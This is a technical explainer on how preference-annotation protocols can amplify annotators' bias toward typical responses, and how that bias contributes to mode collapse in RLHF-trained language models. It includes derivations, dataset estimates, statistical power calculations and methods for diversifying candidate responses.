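# How annotation protocols strengthen or weaken annotators' preference for typical responses

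## What preference collection is and why familiar answers can win

Preference collection means asking people, called annotators, which of a language model's responses they think are better, and keeping their answers to train or evaluate a model. These judgments, stored with the prompts and responses, make up a preference dataset. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and adjusts it until it behaves as an assistant and produces responses that people like.

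Assistants built this way tend to give the same few responses when many would be acceptable, a problem researchers call mode collapse. On their project page about the problem, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all answering a request for a coffee joke with the same joke. Their explanation starts with annotators, who they argue tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. If they are right, the way a developer collects preferences affects how varied the finished model's responses can be.

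### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a model generates two responses to the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee". In one, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The other describes cold brew as coffee that took a gap year to find itself. Both jokes come from *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads both responses and marks one as better, in this case the first. In other collections, annotators rate each response on a scale, and the developer compares the ratings afterwards.

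One judgment is of little use alone, so developers gather many thousands and train a second model on them. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, a prediction of how much people will like the response. To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(annotator picks A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

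r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the gap between them determines each one's predicted chance of winning. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Anything that consistently sways annotators therefore affects the scores, whether or not the developer intended it.

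In the last step, the chat model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the chat model to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same optimum.

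### The typicality-bias hypothesis

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; presented at ICML 2026) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour conventional text. They measure how conventional a response is by its typicality, which is its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model. A base model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the probability it assigns to a response roughly indicates how ordinary the response is. Typicality bias is the tendency to prefer the more typical of two equally good responses.

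The hypothesis draws on four ideas from psychology. The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. The availability heuristic is their tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. According to schema congruity theory, as Zhang and colleagues use it, people examine information less critically when it fits a mental model they already have.

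Mere exposure has the clearest experimental support. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. Each person saw seven-letter nonsense words on cards for about two seconds at a time and said them aloud. Some words came up once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two never appeared. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and had them guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. He rotated the words across the frequencies, so every word was rare for some people and common for others. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often.

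Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants could only look at, and the effect appeared for all but one of them. He did this because ease of pronunciation might have explained the effect with words, since the words that a separate group found easier to say also tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.46).

It is unclear how far this carries over to an annotator comparing two jokes. Zajonc found that ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, which is consistent with measuring typicality by log-probability. But on a logarithmic curve, each additional exposure adds less. Zajonc discusses an experiment by other researchers that used ordinary English words and found no effect, and he comments that ten more encounters can hardly matter for a word a person has met a thousand times. Annotators mostly read ordinary words. Two candidate responses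 differ in how familiar their combinations of words are, and Zajonc's experiments did not vary that. Later research has also found that liking can fall again after very many repetitions.

The evidence on schema congruity fits the hypothesis less well. *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), which Zhang and colleagues cite, reports three experiments on how people judge new products. The results fitted the prediction that people rate a product higher when it departs moderately from what they expect of its category than when it matches the category or departs from it greatly. On that evidence, a slightly surprising joke should beat a stock one. *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation* (Peracchio and Tybout, 1996) found this advantage only among people who knew little about the product category, while congruity made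 no difference for people who knew a lot.

The psychology makes typicality bias plausible but doesn't settle its direction for every kind of text or reader. Preference data provide stronger support. Zhang and colleagues estimate a clearly positive bias among pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct.

### How a small lean becomes a large one

Zhang and colleagues write the score that annotators' choices imply as a sum:

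r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is a response. The first term, r_true, is how good the response really is for the task. The second contains π_ref(y | x), the probability that the base model gives the response, and the typicality weight α, which is zero if annotators have no bias. The noise term ε is the same for every response to a given prompt.

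Training does not simply maximise this score. It maximises the average, over the model's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the model in training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the reference model π_ref. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

The best possible π follows in a few steps.

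1. At the optimum the expression above has the same value for every response. Otherwise training could still gain by shifting a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value.
2. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof that this solution is the only one.
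3. Putting the three-part score in place of r splits the exponential into three factors: exp(r_true/β), exp(α log π_ref/β) and exp(ε/β).
4. The last factor is identical for all responses to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one.
5. The middle factor is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplied by the π_ref already there, it gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

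If annotators have no bias, γ is 1, and the trained model keeps the base model's proportions among equally good responses. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller, much as lowering the sampling temperature does.

In this example, the base model gives three equally good coffee jokes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 2, squaring gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the third column of the table. The bottom row is the chance that two separate requests produce the same joke.

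| | Base model (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical joke | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Second joke | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Least typical joke | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Same joke twice | 46% | 65% | 89% |

The bias behind these numbers can be hard to notice in the annotations. If β is 0.1, γ = 2 requires an α of only 0.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators with that α would choose the most typical joke over the least typical one about 54% of the time. Yet training would raise the ratio between the two jokes from 6:1 to 36:1. At γ = 4, annotators would choose the typical joke 63% of the time, and the ratio would be 1,296:1.

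Those figures illustrate the mechanism and should not be read as a forecast. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log-probability per token. For a response of L tokens, that average is the total divided by L, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βL). With 20-token jokes, an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 1.15 instead of 4. A published estimate of α therefore cannot be used directly in the formula for γ.

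The other reason is that the derivation uses π_ref both to measure typicality and as the model that training must stay close to. In practice, developers often keep the chat model close to a version that has already had some assistant training. The bias then multiplies that version's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. This still favours typical responses, but it acts on a model that may already produce a narrower range of them.

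In the formula, exp(r_true/β) outweighs the typicality term when one response is clearly better than the rest, so the bias matters little. The bias matters more for jokes, stories, shop names and opinions on contested questions, because many responses are about equally good and typicality can break the tie.

### Other causes of mode collapse

A model can still collapse when α is zero, because the factor exp(r_true/β) magnifies every difference in score, even those too small for anybody to care about. If one joke scores 0.1 higher than another and β is 0.02, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 148. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper's remedy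 is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that a common response receives less reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. The apparent conflict with the result discussed here is mostly a difference in what "mode collapse" means. The third joke at γ = 4 still has a nonzero probability, but a user could ask a thousand times without seeing it.

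The optimisation objective and typicality bias mostly reinforce each other. γ depends on the ratio α/β, so the same annotator bias has a larger effect when a training team lowers β.

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before any preference training, may also reduce the diversity of a model's responses. In this stage, the model learns to imitate example responses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

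| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference stage (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, almost all the loss came before the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues suspect this is because the fine-tuning examples came from just two other models. The preference stage removed much more from Instruct, though Think had little left to lose by then. Neither figure measures human annotators' taste, because Olmo 3's preference pairs are largely synthetic, and a GPT model judged some of them. The comparison shows how much a stage can remove, and that the loss depends on the order of the stages and the data used.

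Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping, because a base model's responses differ partly by being wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. It is harder to tell whether the diversity lost in fiction was worth keeping. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, and 16 from the trained models to fewer than three, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

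In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The stories became more varied with model size in the base models, but generally less varied with size in the tuned ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models fitting a narrow set of examples more tightly. In their own training runs, using more fine-tuning examples lowered diversity further.

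In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) got a better result with different data. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. The two results are compatible if a fine-tuned model's answers become about as varied as the examples it was trained on.

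The format of the conversation may also reduce diversity. A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. *The Price of Format* (2025) attributes a significant loss of variety in meaning and topic to structured templates, though it compared only chat-style and simpler templates and used automatic measures of diversity. Format does not explain all of the loss. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the written reasoning in the Think models, accuracy fell on hard tasks and diversity did not come back.

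Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of collapse because it would narrow a model's outputs even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. This follows from the formula, but the formula doesn't establish how much of any real model's collapse is due to typicality bias. The Olmo results are a reason not to assume that it is the largest cause.

### What a protocol designer controls

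The person who designs a preference collection usually has no say over β, the fine-tuning examples or the chat template. A better protocol cannot restore variety that those have already removed. It can affect how much typicality bias gets into the dataset, and the designer can estimate α in a pilot before paying for the full collection. The decisions that might change it are these:

- Which candidate responses annotators see. Two responses with nearly the same log-probability leave the bias little to work on.
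- Whether annotators compare responses or rate them, and whether they may call a tie. In a forced choice, one without a tie option, between two equally good jokes, typicality can settle the matter.
- What the question and the guidelines ask for. An annotator told to pick the "better" joke has to decide alone whether originality counts.
- Who the annotators are. If Peracchio and Tybout's result carries over from products to text, people who know a genre well may respond differently to a stock example of it.
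- How long annotators have, and how the screen presents the responses. Someone in a hurry may lean more on how easily a text reads.
- Whether annotators judge responses singly or as a set. The police-report joke is fine once, and its flaw appears only when all five responses on the screen are the same joke.
- Whether the dataset keeps the spread of people's choices. If 54 annotators in 100 prefer one joke and the dataset stores only the winner, a near-tie looks the same as a unanimous verdict.

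## Measuring the bias in a dataset or a pilot

Typicality bias is visible only across many pairs, when annotators choose the more typical of two equally good responses more than half the time. A single choice cannot reveal it, because an annotator who picks the more typical of two jokes may simply find it funnier. A designer can check for this pattern the same way in an existing preference dataset or a pilot.

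### The procedure

1. Pair up responses to the same prompt. Some prompts lead to more predictable text than others, and comparing within a prompt removes that difference.
2. Keep the pairs that match on quality, or record the difference in quality so that the analysis can adjust for it. The quality scores should come from a separate judgment, such as a fact check, and not from the choice under study.
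3. Score each response's typicality. Give a base model the prompt followed by the response, and average the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The prompt has to come first because, as Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, short texts otherwise look unpredictable just for being short.
4. Subtract one response's score from the other's to get the typicality gap. Its unit is the nat (a natural-log unit) per token.
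5. Fit a logistic regression of the choice on the gap.

For responses A and B, the regression is

log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = α Δt + b Δq

where Δt is the typicality gap, Δq is the difference in quality, and b is the weight annotators give to quality. In matched pairs Δq is zero. The equation is the Bradley–Terry model with the three-part score from the typicality-bias hypothesis put into it. The shared noise term cancels.

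Suppose A averages −1.4 nats per token and B averages −2.0, a gap of 0.6. With an α of 0.57, the log-odds that an annotator prefers A are 0.34, which is a 58% chance.

Several pairs often come from one prompt, and some share a response. These pairs carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs, so the standard errors have to account for the overlap, usually by treating each prompt as a cluster.

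### The HelpSteer estimate

Zhang and colleagues applied this procedure to the HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). One 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 US contractors scored them from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes. Because the contractors rated each response on its own rather than choosing between two, Zhang and colleagues counted the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner.

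They ran the regression on 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings. They then ran it on 28,283 pairs, adjusting for any difference in correctness. In the table, SD is standard deviation, and the last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Pairs | Base model | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per SD of gap | Change in win chance, −1 to +1 SD | Implied SD of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
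| 6,874 matched | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 17 points | 0.62 |
| 6,874 matched | GLM-4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 19 points | 0.59 |
| 28,283 adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 28 points | 1.29 |
| 28,283 adjusted | GLM-4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 29 points | 1.24 |

The first odds ratio means that when A is one standard deviation more typical than B, the odds of A winning are 1.42 to 1, a probability of 1.42/2.42, or 59%. When A is one standard deviation less typical, its probability of winning is 41%. The 17 points are the difference between these probabilities before rounding, so the advantage over a coin toss is about 9 points.

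The larger analysis has a smaller α but a larger effect per standard deviation, because α is the effect of one nat per token, while the odds ratio is exp(α × SD). Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by α gives the standard deviation, which is about twice as large in the full set as in the matched set. In the full set, annotators gave each nat slightly less weight, but the responses in a pair were further apart. Pairs that differ in correctness probably differ more in other ways too. α is safer for comparing datasets or protocols, because the odds ratio per standard deviation also depends on how far apart the candidate responses are.

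α in HelpSteer is far from zero statistically, but it describes a particular kind of case. The regression needs a winner, so pairs with equal helpfulness ratings could not count. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.85, which makes such ties likely among pairs matched on correctness. Across all equally correct pairs, the lean would be weaker than 59 to 41. The tasks were also some way from coffee jokes: the collection gave extra weight to work such as summarising, rewriting and extracting information, and the average prompt ran to about 2,500 characters.

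### Other explanations for a positive α

Correctness is only part of quality. Wang and colleagues define it as including all the pertinent facts without errors, so a response can be correct but muddled. They rated coherence, meaning consistency and clarity of expression, separately. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, and neither regression adjusts for it.

The omission matters because Wang and colleagues use a base model's perplexity as an automatic measure of coherence. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so it is the typicality score in another form. The estimated α may therefore partly reflect annotators' preference for coherent writing. HelpSteer contains a coherence rating for every response, so adding those ratings to the regression would be an easy way to check this.

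Matching on correctness is also imprecise, since HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor dataset with similar guidelines and at least three annotators per response. The annotators' agreement on correctness was at first only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators' work. Two HelpSteer responses with the same correctness rating may therefore differ in correctness, and if the more typical one is usually more correct, α will include the effect of that difference.

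Matching can also hide some of the bias. If people judge easy text to be truer, as research on processing fluency suggests, annotators will rate typical responses as more correct than they are. In pairs with equal ratings, the atypical response will then tend to be more accurate, and the estimate of α will be too low. A pilot can reduce both errors by having different people judge quality, preferably with reference material.

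Length is another likely confounder. *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.20 between a response's length and its helpfulness in the original HelpSteer. Long responses can also score as more typical per token, because the opening, often the hardest part to predict, makes up a smaller share of the text. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested how well length alone predicts which response people preferred, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length scored 0.61 on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices), 0.59 on WebGPT (answers to questions) and 0.67 on Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit comments). The study then repeated its main test on pairs whose lengths fell in the same 10-word band. A typicality study could do the same, or add the difference in log length to its regression, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did.

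Formatting is harder to adjust for. A numbered list or a stock opening can raise the typicality score and also please readers for reasons unrelated to typicality. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that simple features such as length and refusals had weak effects individually in HH-RLHF, but that their interactions influenced the preferences a model learned. Adjusting for length alone may therefore leave much of the influence of such features uncorrected.

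More covariates will not fully solve the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause a preference, because surface features correlate with one another and partly indicate quality. In a pilot, the designer could have a writer produce two versions of the same joke with the same punchline and length, one in stock phrasing and one in less usual phrasing. A preference for the stock version would be much better evidence of typicality bias than a coefficient from existing pairs, though the rewriting could itself make a joke clumsier.

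### Results from other datasets

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler check on four datasets. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. The table shows the range across five base models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 70B.

| Dataset | Who judged | Agreement with the base models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People, by comparison | 52–56% |
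| HelpSteer2 | People, by rating | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed sources | 59–62% |

All twenty figures are above 50%, though the lowest, 51.6%, is within the margin of error (about 2 points) of 50%. The datasets in the first two rows differ in task, annotators and candidates as well as in protocol. Any of these differences could account for the gap between the rows, so it doesn't establish that comparing responses produces less bias than rating them.

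The check also doesn't control for quality. In HelpSteer2, the two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, which included human writers and models ranging from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. If the better sources wrote more predictable text, the base models would agree with the annotators even if the annotators had no typicality bias. More generally, *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines this kind of agreement only relative to a specified distribution of pairs, so choosing the pairs differently changes the quantity being measured.

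No one appears to have published a direct re-run of the HelpSteer regression. The nearest thing to a failed replication is an earlier, independent study by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured the same kind of agreement on samples of 1,000 pairs, once with the average log-probability per token and once with the probability of the whole response. These are the ranges for the seven base models they tested:

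| Dataset | Per token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | 50–53% | about 46% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation split | 50–54% | 40–42% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training split | 56–58% | 35–36% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | 41–45% | 24–25% |

With 1,000 pairs the margin of error is about 3 points, so most of the per-token results for HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, where people compared the responses, are indistinguishable from chance. In the Reddit data, the same models pick the preferred comment clearly more than half the time in one split and clearly less than half in the other. Those preferences come from votes rather than annotators, but such a large difference within one dataset shows how much the result depends on which pairs are chosen.

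These results weaken the claim that annotators always prefer typical responses. They do not contradict a positive α, because Chen and colleagues did not control for quality either. Annotators may favour typical text among equally good responses and still choose a less typical response when it is more informative. Raw agreement, whether 50% or 60%, cannot separate the effects of typicality and quality, so a designer should use it as a quick screen and run the matched regression before drawing conclusions.

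### Why α cannot go straight into γ

The last two columns of that table show opposite results for HH-RLHF, AlpacaFarm and the Reddit training split, mainly because of length. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response, and people often prefer the longer response.

Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 nats, and another has 150 tokens with an average of −1.2. The longer response is more typical per token but far less probable as a whole, because its total log-probability is −180 nats, against −150 for the shorter one. An annotator who picks the longer response therefore raises α if typicality is measured per token, and lowers α if it is measured over the whole response.

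The formula for γ requires a whole-response α. The length-corrected exponent, 1 + α/(βL), only partially fixes this, because L varies between responses, so no single γ describes the trained model. Estimating α from whole-response probabilities does not solve the problem either. In AlpacaFarm, that estimate would probably be negative, which would imply that training makes the model's responses more varied, when the annotators may simply have wanted more detail.

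A per-token α is still useful for comparing protocols on the same pairs. To learn how much a dataset reduces diversity, a developer has to train a model on it and measure the diversity of the model's responses.

### Comparing two protocols

Estimates of α from two separate collections are hard to compare, for the same reasons as the four datasets. A designer who wants to know whether a new protocol weakens the bias should draw one pool of pairs, randomly assign annotators to the two protocols, and have both groups judge the whole pool. If the budget allows only one judgment per pair, the designer can randomly assign each pair to one protocol instead. When the protocols differ in whom they recruit, the designer can't randomly assign annotators, but both groups can still judge the same pairs. The order of the two responses on the screen should be random in every case.

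One regression then covers both arms:

log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = α Δt + b Δq + T (δ Δt + d Δq)

T is 0 under the old protocol and 1 under the new one. The typicality weight is α under the old protocol and α + δ under the new one. The test is whether δ, the coefficient on the interaction between protocol and typicality, differs from zero. Controls such as length should each have a main term and an interaction with T, in case the protocol changes their influence too.

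Testing each arm separately and comparing whether each result is significant is a mistake. With 900 pairs per arm, an α of 0.57 under the old protocol would be statistically significant and an α of 0.29 under the new one would not. But the difference between them would be only about one standard error, which is weak evidence that changing the protocol had any effect.

A fall in α can also come from careless annotators. Suppose the new protocol is so tiring that annotators decide half the pairs by tossing a coin. Both α and b, the weight on quality, then drop by about half because the dataset is noisier, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

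The improvement may also be lost in training. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so halving every score is equivalent to doubling β. If a training team then lowers β to compensate for the weaker scores, it also restores the bias. The designer should therefore check that α has fallen relative to b. Matched pairs can't be used to estimate b, so the pool also needs some pairs with a known difference in quality.

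### How many pairs the comparison needs

The HelpSteer results give a starting point for the sample size. Suppose the old protocol has an α of 0.57, the value Zhang and colleagues found with Llama, and a new protocol halves it. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting that change with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

1. The difference to detect is 0.57/2, or about 0.285.
2. For that power and significance level, the difference must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error can therefore be at most 0.102.
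3. For two independent arms of equal size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one arm. Each arm therefore needs a standard error of about 0.072.
4. The reported standard error was 0.073 with 6,874 pairs. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so each arm needs about 7,100.

The same scaling gives the other figures in this table.

| Aim | Matched pairs needed |
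|---|---|
| Detect an α of 0.57 under one protocol | 900 |
| Detect that a new protocol removes the bias | 1,800 per arm |
| Detect that it halves the bias | 7,100 per arm |
| Detect that it cuts the bias by a quarter | 28,400 per arm |

A pilot of a thousand pairs can thus show whether a bias as large as HelpSteer's exists, but it is too small to detect most improvements. The calculation treats the two arms as independent. If annotators in both arms judge the same pairs, some of the variation between pairs cancels out, and somewhat fewer pairs are needed.

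Better pairs may reduce it much further. For independent pairs that are close to evenly matched, the standard error of α is roughly 2/(SD × √N), where SD is the standard deviation of the typicality gap. This formula gives about 0.039 for the HelpSteer matched set, but the reported standard error is nearly twice that. Overlap between pairs from the same prompt could explain the excess, as could a few responses with extreme scores. If a pilot used one pair per prompt and avoided such extremes, about 2,000 pairs per arm might be enough to detect a halving of α.

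The formula also implies that doubling the spread of typicality gaps would cut the required number of pairs to a quarter, but the HelpSteer results are a reason not to rely on this. The full set had four times as many pairs as the matched set and twice the spread, so the standard error should have fallen from 0.073 to about 0.017, but it fell only to 0.048. Widely separated responses are also harder to match on quality. It is safer to plan for 7,000 pairs per arm, compute the standard error from the first thousand judgments without looking at δ, and then revise the target.

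## Choosing which candidate responses annotators see

Annotators can only choose among the candidate responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, religious annotators still have to choose, and the dataset records a preference for whichever secular reply they disliked least. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because none of them can compare a secular reply with a religious one.

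The selection of candidates also determines how much the responses differ in typicality, and so how many of annotators' choices typicality bias can change. A more varied set covers more of what people want, but it may also pair a typical response with an unusual one more often.

### Ways to produce candidates

A designer can combine any of these methods:

- Sample one model repeatedly. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Most preference datasets use this method, with one model or several.
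- Raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens come up more often.
- Sample from several models.
- Ask one model for several different responses in a single prompt.
- Have people write responses.
- Generate many responses and show annotators a varied subset.

Sampling temperature is the easiest setting to change, but it mainly affects wording, and two responses can share few words and still give the same advice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed in the responses.

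A designer can get more varied candidates by changing the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask a model for several responses at once, such as five jokes, with a probability for each. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as when they ask for one response at a time, but quality drops if the prompt asks for too many. A variant of the prompt asks only for responses with probabilities below a threshold, which gives the designer rough control over how unusual the candidates are. The model generates these probabilities as part of its answer, so the designer would still have to score typicality with a base model.

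Human-written responses can show what the models leave out. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked about 200 people in each of five countries to write the responses they would want to four prompts. They used the answers to help decide which differences in values to study. Using human responses as candidates is harder, because differences between the sources can look like typicality bias, as they may have in HelpSteer2. Paid writers may also use a chatbot. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paid people to write responses in a small pilot for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but left the results out because they suspected that a language model had written most of the responses.

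### How alike models' responses are

Sampling from several models helps only if the models differ, and Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that they mostly do not. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also measured the similarity of responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of the cases they examined, a single model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8.

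Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence using 15 mostly newer models and responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They do not dispute that the time metaphors are concentrated. A river appeared in 81% of the 750 new responses and in 90% of the 2,150 original ones. But weaving, the second cluster, appeared in only 3% of the original responses. The rest used many rarer images, such as thieves, trains and glaciers. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

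Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection is to the baseline for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt with responses to different prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one question would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs in the original study. Models do repeat themselves more than the prompt alone would explain, but by less than the original comparison implied. Nobody has collected a matching set of human responses, which may also be similar, since people have been calling time a river since antiquity.

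This concentration matters when choosing candidates, even if people are just as repetitive. Of the new responses built on a single metaphor, 85% used a river. Two responses drawn at random from that pool would both use a river 72% of the time, and four would all use one about half the time, so annotators would mostly be comparing ways to phrase the same idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés. All five raised the embedding measures of diversity. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant, and many more responses became impossible to classify. A request for originality may therefore produce stranger phrasing, which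 a typicality score picks up, without producing many new ideas.

### The Community Alignment study

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared models with people directly. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose the best of four responses. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

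Most of the sets used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle of both scales but spread widely in all directions, and the countries differed little from one another.

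The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response leaned further towards one end than the balanced response did. In English, nearly all the models were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, which is accurate enough for such a lopsided result. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards the other side.

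This comparison has the human reference point that the hivemind evidence lacks, although people were choosing among prepared responses and not writing their own.

When a model generates four candidates independently, its most likely answer can come up four times. Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely to be included. They use a single prompt that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes the responses one after another, so each can differ from those before it.

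Averaged over the models, 15% of independently sampled sets of four contained at least one traditional response, compared with 60% of sets generated with the new prompt. The share with at least one response expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt mentions neither value, so the models could evidently produce such responses but rarely did so by default.

The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. The dataset includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. The team also told the model to make each response self-contained and to leave out openings such as "From Y perspective", which would have made the difference explicit. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three responses from the new prompt and one default response. In later turns, all four came from the new prompt.

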